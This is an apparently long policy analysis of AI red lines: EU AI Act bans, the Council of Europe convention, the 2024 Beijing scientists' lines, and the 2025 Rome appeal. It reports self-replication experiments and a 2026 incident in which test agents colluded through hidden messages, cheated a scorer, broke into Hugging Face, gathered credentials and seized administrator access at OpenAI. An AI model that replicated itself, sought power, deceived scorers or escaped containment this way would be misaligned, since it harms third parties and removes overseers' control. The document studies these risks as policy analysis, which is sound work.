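None of the bans applies to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of who operates it. For example, the European Commission says the Act does not cover a private firm's use of live face recognition to gather intelligence for a national agency. The Act does apply if the police borrow that system to look for a burglar, or if a company sells a product for both police and intelligence work.

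The preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI, including autonomous weapons. Rights groups fear that governments will use the exclusion as a loophole, for instance by classing the surveillance of activists or migrants as a national security matter.

EU case law gives some protection against this. The Court of Justice has tied national security to serious threats such as terrorism, held that road safety falls outside it, and ruled that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. But somebody has to bring a case, and people rarely know that an intelligence service is watching them. The critics seem right that the national security exclusion is a larger gap than the police exceptions, which at least require a record of each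 use.

### Enforcement so far

Authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It also described enforcement as highly scattered, with different authorities in the same country sometimes responsible for different bans.

The lack of cases could mean that companies withdrew their worst products in time, or that nobody was looking for violations. Laws older than the AI Act had also dealt with some of the same conduct. Data protection authorities in several countries fined the American company Clearview AI for scraping faces from the internet, and the Dutch authority found that the tax administration's blacklist of suspected fraudsters was unlawful.

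The 2026 amendments partly centralise enforcement. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover until a company complies.

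### A treaty that bans nothing

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) is binding but contains no list of banned practices. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can therefore comply with the article by considering a ban on predictive policing and deciding against it.

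Each party can also choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to companies, as Norway has promised to do, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and parties needn't apply it to national security.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It is not yet in force because it needs four more, and since the EU isn't a member, at least three of those must come from members. The EU's ratification changes little inside the EU, which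 declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act.

The weak wording probably helped to attract signatures. It is hard to imagine the United States signing a treaty that contained Article 5.

### Self-replication, loss of control and superintelligence

The bans in Article 5 concern what people do to other people with AI. The article does not ban AI systems that copy themselves, systems that escape human control, or superintelligence. The 2026 additions oblige developers to control a system's output, but they deal with images and recordings that harm the person depicted.

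The Act covers the other dangers in its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, including to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could widely harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission can apply these duties even to models below the Act's computing threshold.

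The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The preamble's list of risks to consider includes unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. The legislators therefore knew about these dangers and chose to have developers manage them. A more detailed, voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of loss of control, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and not proceed with a model that fails those criteria.

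This resembles the conditional prohibitions in companies' own safety policies, except that a regulator can check compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and to order a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is less than half that for the prohibited practice of using AI to infer employees' emotions.

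If a developer finds during testing that its model has copied itself to an outside server without permission, the incident breaches a red line like the one the scientists drew in Beijing. The Act requires the developer to take the incident into account as evidence, but the developer may still sell the model if it can show that it has reduced the risk enough. Adding self-replication to the list in Article 5 would not change the result for this incident, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or goes into service.

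## The Beijing statement of 2024 on what AI systems must not do

The statement came from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University had started the series the year before. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists about two dozen signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, as well as the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a head of research at ByteDance. None of the signatories worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements.

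Participants in the first dialogue, held near Oxford in October 2023, had already called for red lines. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they wanted crossing any line to lead to the immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies. They left defining the lines for later. The scientists in Beijing defined them but dropped the shutdown rule.

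### The five lines

Each line starts with the words "No AI system should" or a slight variant. The table gives the rest.

| Line | Wording | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An action |
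| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction"; nor may a system breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | Mainly an effect on what people can do |
| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability |
| Deception | "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines | An ability |

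The first red line also covers an AI system that creates a new system of similar or greater ability. Otherwise, a model could train a better successor without crossing the line, as long as it didn't copy itself.

The statement is short and doesn't argue for each red line separately. The signatories' general reason was that misuse of AI and loss of control over it could be catastrophic, or even threaten human existence, within our lifetimes. They expected both risks to grow as AI approaches or passes human intelligence. The red lines seem to fit these concerns. The ones on weapons and cyberattacks deal largely with misuse. Copying and power seeking matter for loss of control, because people can't shut down a system if they don't know where all its copies are. Deception matters because a system that can hide its abilities can pass tests for the other red lines.

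The signatories also appealed to the Cold War, when coordination between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the dialogues to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell's 1955 manifesto, which led to regular conferences of scientists from both blocs. The comparison is a good one for what scientists can do, because physicists who distrusted each other's governments could still agree on what a bomb does and how to detect a test, and diplomats could use that agreement later.

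The analogy with nuclear arms control is weaker on enforcement. Arms inspectors count missiles and silos, which are large and hard to move, whereas a trained model is a set of files. Governments also owned the warheads, while private companies own most of the leading models.

### Abilities and actions

The line on self-copying bans AI systems from being able to copy themselves without approval. Suppose a developer tells a new model to copy itself to a second computer in a sealed laboratory, and the model does so. This would not breach a ban on the act of copying without approval, because a person approved the copy. But the test is good evidence that the model has the ability that the line bans.

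If the model instead fails at the task, the developer learns much less, because the instructions may have been poor, the model may have lacked a tool that somebody will soon give it, or it may have failed on purpose. However many times the model fails, some doubt remains about whether it complies with a ban on an ability, although a single success can establish a breach.

It is also unclear what "able" covers. If it means only the model's skill, the words about approval add almost nothing, because a model that can copy itself with permission has the skill to do it without permission. The skill is also fairly ordinary, since it consists of moving files, installing software and starting a program. Banning it would come close to banning competent coding agents.

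Alternatively, "able" could refer to the model together with the controls around it. A model with the skill to copy itself would then comply as long as those controls reliably stopped it from doing so. This reading is more sensible, but it means a test result holds only for the set of controls tested. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them without the developer's controls.

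The power-seeking line avoids these problems because it doesn't prohibit useful skills. But testers have to find out what a system *will* do, including in situations that no test has reproduced. A clean record in a thousand trials is reassuring only if the system behaves the same way when the stakes are real. The word "unduly" is vague, but it would be workable if it meant "beyond what the task needs and the owner has allowed". An agent could then invest a client's money successfully, even though it would control more money every day.

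Other words leave similar gaps:

- "Substantially", in the weapons line, needs a baseline. A novice with a chatbot may do far better than a novice with a search engine, while an experienced virologist gains nothing. The reference to the two weapons conventions is also odd, because those treaties bind states.
- "Serious" has no sum attached. A loss of €200,000 could close a small clinic and would barely show in a large bank's accounts. "Equivalent harm" might or might not include stolen private data.
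- "Consistently" means that fooling the testers once is not enough to cross the deception line. A system that could fool them every time would cross it, but they would have no direct way of knowing.

### The plan for enforcement

The signatories wanted governments to start immediately by having developers register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Governments would then know about the most advanced AI within their borders and could stop a dangerous model from spreading or running.

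National regulators would then adopt matching rules against crossing the red lines. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met the global standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. If a country had no rule against AI systems copying themselves without approval, its AI companies could therefore be unable to sell abroad, even if their own systems were safe. That threat might persuade a small exporter to adopt the rules, but it is harder to see who would shut out the United States or China, whose developers make most of the leading models.

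Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that a system will not cross a line, and IDAIS suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as ways to do so. Aircraft makers and drug companies already bear a similar burden of proof. For the three lines worded as abilities, however, developers would have to prove that a system lacks the ability, which tests alone can't do.

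The scientists also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They gave no calculation for this share. They wanted tests for the red lines to be ready before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them.

On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research organisation FAR.AI, records that officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account is not independent, because FAR.AI's head signed the statement, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything.

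### Venice, Shanghai and London

The September 2024 dialogue in Venice addressed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. It adds early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a line. Limited testing is enough for models below these thresholds, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continues. Companies' own safety policies already used such thresholds, and the scientists wanted to harmonise them.

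This helps solve the problem of proving a negative. The Venice signatories accepted that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A threshold below the red line leaves room for error, and a safety case can include the controls around the model. The signatories also wanted monitoring after release, partly because AI systems may interact with one another in ways testers haven't predicted.

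The Venice statement also addressed verification, the weakest part of the Cold War comparison. The signatories argued that rival states had been willing to make specific agreements because they had verification methods they trusted. They proposed international funds to develop such methods for AI, including audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms on AI chips. Some of these were not yet usable, which is presumably why the signatories asked for research funds before asking for a treaty.

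The Shanghai statement of July 2025 focused on deception, saying that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. The addition of "propensity" was important because it extends the claim from what systems can do to what they tend to do. The organisers' summary calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. In *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Gu (2025) compares the Beijing statement to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in *Journey to the West*. On Gu's account, the Beijing statement focused on restraining developers and preventing abuse, while the Shanghai statement focused on keeping very capable systems aligned with human values and under human control.

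The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, returned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises a warning that, within a year, people with minimal technical skill and no state backing would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after. They asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and build their capacity to test them. Tsinghua published the summary on 3 June, five weeks before a serious AI-driven cyberattack that no criminal had ordered.

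### Has an AI system copied itself?

By December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai had announced that two fairly ordinary models had crossed the statement's first red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba, each with roughly 70 billion parameters. The team connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. The system built on Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50 per cent of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's did so in 90 per cent. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded. Xudong Pan, the 2024 paper's first author, later signed the Shanghai statement.

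The technology site BGR objected that the models could copy themselves only because the researchers had supplied tools and prompts. The objection isn't very strong, since people now routinely give AI agents such tools, and the Beijing red line covers systems, not bare models. A better objection is that the test was too easy. The agent already had access to the place where the copy would run, so it didn't have to break in, pay for computing power or hide from anyone.

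In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*. In it, Black and colleagues divided replication into four stages: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. Models could rent cloud computers and steal poorly protected weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but were improving quickly.

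The two teams tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Fudan researchers ran one short version of the whole process, while the institute tested harder versions of many of its parts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the Fudan evidence for autonomous replication as "weakly plausible" and the RepliBench evidence against it as "weakly implausible". The reviewers see a substantial gap between completing component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. But they weigh only those two studies on this question, and both used models that are now well over a year old.

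Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software needed to run it. Its two test scenarios give an agent a reason to copy itself. In one, the agent has to keep a busy service running smoothly, and in the other, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources. These scenarios come closer to measuring an agent's tendency to copy itself than a direct order to replicate does.

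The strongest evidence so far that AI systems can replicate themselves comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether an AI agent could, by itself, break into another computer, transfer a model's full weights and start a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single high-end graphics processor, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33 per cent, compared with 0 per cent for the older GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers also showed that a copy could break into another machine and make another copy, in a chain of three steps.

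OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's weights, so the agent in the GPT-5.4 figure was presumably installing a different model. Under the Beijing wording, this would count only if that model were of similar or greater ability. The Qwen result doesn't depend on such a comparison, because the model transferred its own weights.

Under a literal reading of the first red line, some systems are already able to copy themselves without a person's help, and anyone can download at least one of them. If "able" takes the surrounding controls into account, whether a system can copy itself depends on where it is running. None of these experiments shows that a system could fund itself and keep running while people tried to remove it, which is the danger that justifies banning unapproved copying.

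### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It started tens of thousands of agents, each assigned to break into a practice program by exploiting one particular flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the specified flaw offers no way in.

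METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly while looking for a way to cheat. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack didn't improve their scores, because they were trying to beat a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

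To cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, the agents had to be able to execute such an attack "autonomously", and the evidence that they could is strong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw in the practice program, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. METR notes that agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. That would help to explain their behaviour, but an order from another agent is not human direction.

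A red line should presumably still apply when many copies of a model share the work. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. A defender of OpenAI might argue that no single "AI system" did the work, because the agents divided it up. METR believes that together they reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone.

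The harm is harder to judge. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI's later account adds that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs.

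None of this gives a figure for the loss. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports a large demand, but TechSpot describes it as a request for transparency and computing resources rather than damages. METR couldn't determine the loss either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise.

The Beijing line bans the ability to carry out attacks that cause serious losses, so it can apply here even though such losses have not been proven. Agents with that much control over a company's machines could presumably have deleted data or shut down services that many developers rely on. The fairest reading is that the internal model crossed the line, at least when many copies worked together.

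The Beijing roadmap covers systems that a company has developed as well as those it has deployed, so it applies to OpenAI's internal model, and the controls around that model failed. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on its public products, and METR thinks the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is a reasonable defence of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model.

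The line on power seeking is easier to apply. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. By 19 July, agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. Taking control of the developer's computers without permission is surely seeking power "unduly", however that word is defined.

The evidence on deception is weaker. Agents falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined. The cases it found were small, obvious attempts to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That falls short of "consistently" misleading designers or regulators. However, the investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material,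 and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model misled them.

The incident also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, and Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The agents' activity then caused an outage in early July. The leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or what it meant, so the company fixed some of the weaknesses and restarted the tests. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

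The scientists in Beijing had asked developers to test rigorously whether models can carry out cyberattacks. Such a test requires letting a model attempt one, and in this case the test environment failed to contain the model. OpenAI has since restricted access to the research model and promised stricter isolation for future tests.

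## The Rome appeal of 2025 on human dignity and control

Eighteen months after the Beijing meeting, three of the scientists who had signed its statement, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, helped write another set of limits in Rome. *Fraternity in the age of AI* is an appeal to Pope Leo XIV, "all Global Leaders" and "all People of Good Will". It lists eleven "principles and red lines" without marking which are which. The Beijing red lines mostly concern what an AI system can do, whereas the Rome appeal begins with what is special about human beings and demands that AI never have legal rights.

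### How the appeal came about

The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body named after Pope Francis's 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, launched the project after Pope Leo's election in May 2025. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025) is a first-hand account by one of the drafters. After several online meetings, most of the group met in the Vatican on 11 September, where they cut adjectives, debated what "superintelligence" means and argued over commas. They presented the text the next day at a world meeting on fraternity that the foundation had organised.

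An online copy of *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists eighteen drafters. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on AI, was the scientific coordinator, and the journalist Riccardo Luna ran the group. The others included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Nigerian digital rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma and several entrepreneurs. The list also includes the musician will.i.am, though LeggeZero counts him among the supporters who joined later. The Nobel laureates Maria Ressa and Giorgio Parisi also signed the appeal, but no government or AI company did. The pope received it but did not sign it, so it isn't Church teaching.

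In *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, Boersch recalls lively debate among the drafters over defence and security. Boersch, an investor and probably "the most pragmatic voice in the room", has reservations about some of the recommendations.

### Sorting the eleven items

The table lists an item as a prohibition if a reader can describe an act that would break it without first having to decide how much is too much. It lists all other items as aims.

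| Item | Key wording | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human life and dignity | AI "must never" threaten or diminish life, dignity or rights | Aim | Names no act, and almost any harmful use could count |
| 2. A tool, not an authority | Building uncontrollable systems or over-delegating decisions "must be legally prohibited" | Prohibition | Names an act and demands a law against it |
| 3. Accountability | AI "cannot be granted legal personhood" or rights | Prohibition | A legislature either grants the status or doesn't |
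| 4. Life-and-death decisions | AI "must never be allowed" to make them | Prohibition | Names a kind of decision and has no exception |
| 5. Safe and ethical development | Safety, transparency and ethics "at its core" | Aim | Requires care and testing but rules nothing out |
| 6. Stewardship | Nobody "should" weaponize AI for coercion, social scoring and other listed purposes | Prohibition | Names uses, some of them without a qualifier |
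| 7. Responsible design | Design should "avoid unintentional and catastrophic effects" | Aim | Designers can do more or less of this |
| 8. No AI monopoly | Benefits "should not be monopolized" | Aim | Sets no limit on market share |
| 9. No human devaluation | AI should help people "flourish in their chosen pursuits" | Aim | Describes a good result |
| 10. Ecological responsibility | Resource demands "must be managed responsibly and sustainably" | Aim | Depends on what is responsible |
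| 11. No irresponsible global competition | Avoid "an irresponsible race" | Aim | Each side can blame the other, as with Asilomar's arms-race principle |

By this count, the appeal contains four prohibitions and seven aims. The strength of an item's verb does not reliably show which kind it is. Item 1 uses the strongest wording in the appeal, "must never", but someone trying to follow it would still have to decide whether a given chatbot or hiring tool diminishes human dignity. Item 6 uses only "should not", yet a city that starts scoring its residents with AI clearly violates it.

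Item 6 is still the weakest of the four. It applies to mass surveillance only if it is "unwarranted" and to wars of aggression only if they are "illegal", so a government can claim that its surveillance is warranted. The copy of the text that lists the drafters changes "should not" to "must never" in this item and drops "unwarranted". Anyone who quotes that copy will report a stricter limit than the group agreed on.

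Item 5 requires independent testing before deployment. Once a company has done the tests and an "adequate" risk assessment, the item prohibits nothing. It could arguably still count as a red line, because a company that releases an untested model has clearly failed to comply.

Two of the appeal's most concrete demands are not in the list. The appeal calls for a binding treaty with an independent oversight body. LeggeZero compares this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency and imagines it inspecting large AI laboratories. The appeal also calls for a right "to live free of AI", which LeggeZero says could in practice require public services to offer a human alternative and not penalise the people who choose it.

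### Only humans have moral agency

Items 2, 3 and 4 all draw on the claim in item 3 that "only humans have moral and legal agency". The appeal doesn't argue for this claim, but the Catholic Church had published an argument eight months earlier in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Pope Francis approved. The note describes a moral agent as someone who acts freely, accepts the consequences and can listen to the voice of conscience. On its account, AI can't do this because it works by calculation, has no body or personal history, and pursues goals that people gave it. Greater capability wouldn't change this, and a footnote adds that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature".

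The reasoning from this claim to the three prohibitions is presumably something like this:

- Somebody has to answer for a decision that can end a life. A machine can't answer for anything, so it must not make the decision.
- People can answer for a system only while they control it. Nobody could answer for an uncontrollable system, so nobody may build one.
- Legal rights and duties belong to those who can answer for their actions. AI can't, so it must remain an object in law, as a car is.

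The ban on uncontrollable systems hardly depends on the claim about agency. If nobody could stop a system from shutting down a country's power supply, the danger would be reason enough not to build it, whether or not it had a conscience. The ban on legal personhood depends on the claim much more, because that ban would also apply to harmless AI systems.

The legal half of the claim is wrong about existing law. A company can own a building, sign a contract and go to court, and item 3 itself lists companies, institutes and governments among those who bear responsibility. In the claim's defense, nearly all companies today act only through their people, but this would be much less true of a company whose directors let AI agents do all the work. Such a company could give an AI system most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without any legislature granting that status, and item 3 does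 not address this.

### Uncontrollable systems and over-delegation

Item 2 bans *building* an uncontrollable system, so it applies earlier than the termination duty in the Universal Guidelines. But a law based on it would need a test that developers can apply before they know how the system behaves.

The appeal contains no such test, and control comes in degrees. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment, but OpenAI could still restrict access to the model afterwards. Readers could disagree about whether that system was uncontrollable or just badly supervised. A legislator would have to specify what people must be able to do, such as stop the system within a certain time, and who must prove that they can. The scientists in Beijing had at least put the burden of proof on developers.

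"Over-delegating" is worse, because it already means delegating too much, which everyone opposes. A bank that lets software approve small loans has delegated a decision, and so has a judge who adopts whatever sentence a program recommends, but item 2 doesn't help anyone decide where the limit lies between them. Item 2 would become a red line only if somebody attached a list of decisions that must not be delegated, roughly as the EU did in Article 5.

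The item ends with a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, which "should not be allowed until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, as well as "clear and broad public consent".

### The defibrillator test

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat from inside the chest. When it detects a rhythm that would kill the patient within minutes, it gives the heart an electric shock without anyone's approval. The appeal doesn't define AI, so a manufacturer could say that a defibrillator contains none if it follows fixed rules written by engineers. That would be harder to argue if the manufacturer replaced the rules with a model trained on recordings of thousands of hearts because the model was better at telling dangerous rhythms from harmless ones.

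Item 4 is meant to protect human dignity, but read literally, it forbids this device. The model decides whether to give the shock, and the patient's life depends on that decision. Healthcare is one of the areas where the ban applies "especially", along with armed conflict, law enforcement, border control and the courts. There is no exception for emergencies, for decisions that save a life or for patients who agreed in advance. To comply, the device would have to send its reading to a doctor and wait for an answer while the patient's heart pumped almost no blood, and patients would die as a result.

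The drafters can't have wanted this, and two of them have offered looser versions. Under Boersch's version, people should never delegate such decisions "entirely" to algorithms. That would permit the defibrillator, because the patient chose to have it and a cardiologist adjusted its settings. But "entirely" allows too much. A hospital could let a program decide who gets its last intensive care bed, have a doctor review the program's criteria once a year, and say that it had not delegated the decision entirely. A commander could make the same argument about an autonomous weapon.

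LeggeZero's rule is that no AI system should be able to "autonomously decide to kill or harm". This permits the defibrillator, because its shock is meant to save the patient. It might also permit the program that allocates beds, because its operators could say that it withholds treatment and doesn't harm anyone. But LeggeZero also opposes letting an algorithm decide alone on a patient's treatment, which could rule out the defibrillator, since a shock is treatment. The defibrillator could also be ruled out by the Vatican's note, which states that decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI".

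Trębski (2025), in *Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church*, draws a more promising distinction between a machine's "decisions", which are computations, and human "choices", which require ethical reflection. On this view, the patient and the cardiologist made the choice when they agreed on the implant, and the device only works out whether the treatment is needed now. Item 4 could then read: "No AI system may decide that a person should die, or who should go without life-saving treatment. A device may give emergency treatment that the patient agreed to in advance, within limits set by a doctor."

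This would allow the defibrillator and forbid the program that allocates beds. It would still be a red line, because consent and a doctor's limits either exist or don't. But a fully automatic defibrillator in a railway station treats unconscious strangers who have not consented, so the exception would have to cover them too.

Even the improved wording leaves open how to divide liability when the model makes a mistake. If the model misreads a patient's heart rhythm, gives no shock and the patient dies, item 3 makes developers, vendors, companies, deployers, users, institutes and governments all responsible, and the patient arguably counts as a user.

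### Should AI never have legal status?

LeggeZero gives three reasons for the bar on legal personhood. First, companies and politicians could otherwise use an AI system to avoid blame. LeggeZero's example is Albania, whose government had just presented an AI system as a minister. Second, equating algorithms with people would damage human dignity. Third, an AI system's rights, such as a right to its own preservation, could conflict with the rights of people.

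Those who are open to limited legal personhood reply that legal status is a tool and doesn't have to express respect. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it has a conscience. In the same year, the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, making them responsible for repairing damage they cause. The attraction is that a victim could claim against the robot's own fund without having to establish whether the model, the software around it or the operator was at fault.

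The drafters can reasonably answer that a legislature can make operators buy insurance and pay for damage regardless of fault, which gets victims their money just as quickly. Separate legal status would mainly add a limit on what the people behind the system can lose, the liability shield that LeggeZero warns about.

Some legal scholars, including Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, make a different argument, based on safety. If advanced AI systems could own property and make contracts, they would benefit from peaceful cooperation with people and stand to lose from conflict. The drafters would presumably reply that a system with its own goals becomes more dangerous when it also has money and can hire lawyers. A right to preservation would be especially bad, because people might need a court's permission to shut down a misbehaving system.

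The moral objection to the bar is harder to answer. Philosophers distinguish a moral agent, who can be responsible for actions, from a moral patient, whose suffering or interests matter morally. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, and on many views the same is true of most animals. So even if AI never becomes a moral agent, it doesn't follow that it can never have rights. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, among others, argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be moral patients, and that people should prepare for this.

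The evidence on whether AI systems feel anything is limited. Mind Matters (2026) reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the Vatican that his team finds internal states in models that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear and grief. Olah didn't claim to know what this means and asked for "ongoing discernment". A state can affect a system in some of the ways fear does without the system feeling anything.

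In reply to the philosophers, *Antiqua et nova* says that human dignity comes from being created in the image of God and doesn't depend on abilities, so a baby or an unconscious person has it in full. On this view, a machine lacks that dignity whatever it can do, because it isn't created in God's image. This is consistent, but it persuades only people who accept the premise, and the appeal was written for people of every faith and none. Without the theology, the appeal has no argument for moving from "AI is not an agent" to "AI can have no rights".

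A better reply for a secular reader is that protection doesn't require rights. Many countries punish cruelty to animals even though their laws treat animals as property. A legislature could forbid cruelty to AI systems, if that ever made sense, and still comply with item 3. The ban is therefore less harmful than its critics fear, although such laws have often protected animals poorly.

The permanent bar on legal status for AI remains hard to defend. Item 2 would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agree to it, but item 3 would deny AI any legal status forever, even if every scientist came to agree that some systems can suffer. The drafters could have added a similar condition to item 3. They may have thought that companies would immediately start arguing that the condition had been met.

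### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Church had been involved in an earlier, much milder text. On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with bioethics, signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They are close to the OECD's. Under the first, AI systems should be explainable "in principle".

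The Rome Call has one sentence that looks like a red line: AI "must never be used to exploit people in any way". The text doesn't define "exploit", and advertisers, employers and casinos would all deny that they exploit anyone. The EU's later ban on exploiting vulnerable people is much more specific. On face recognition, the Rome Call only encourages "new forms of regulation".

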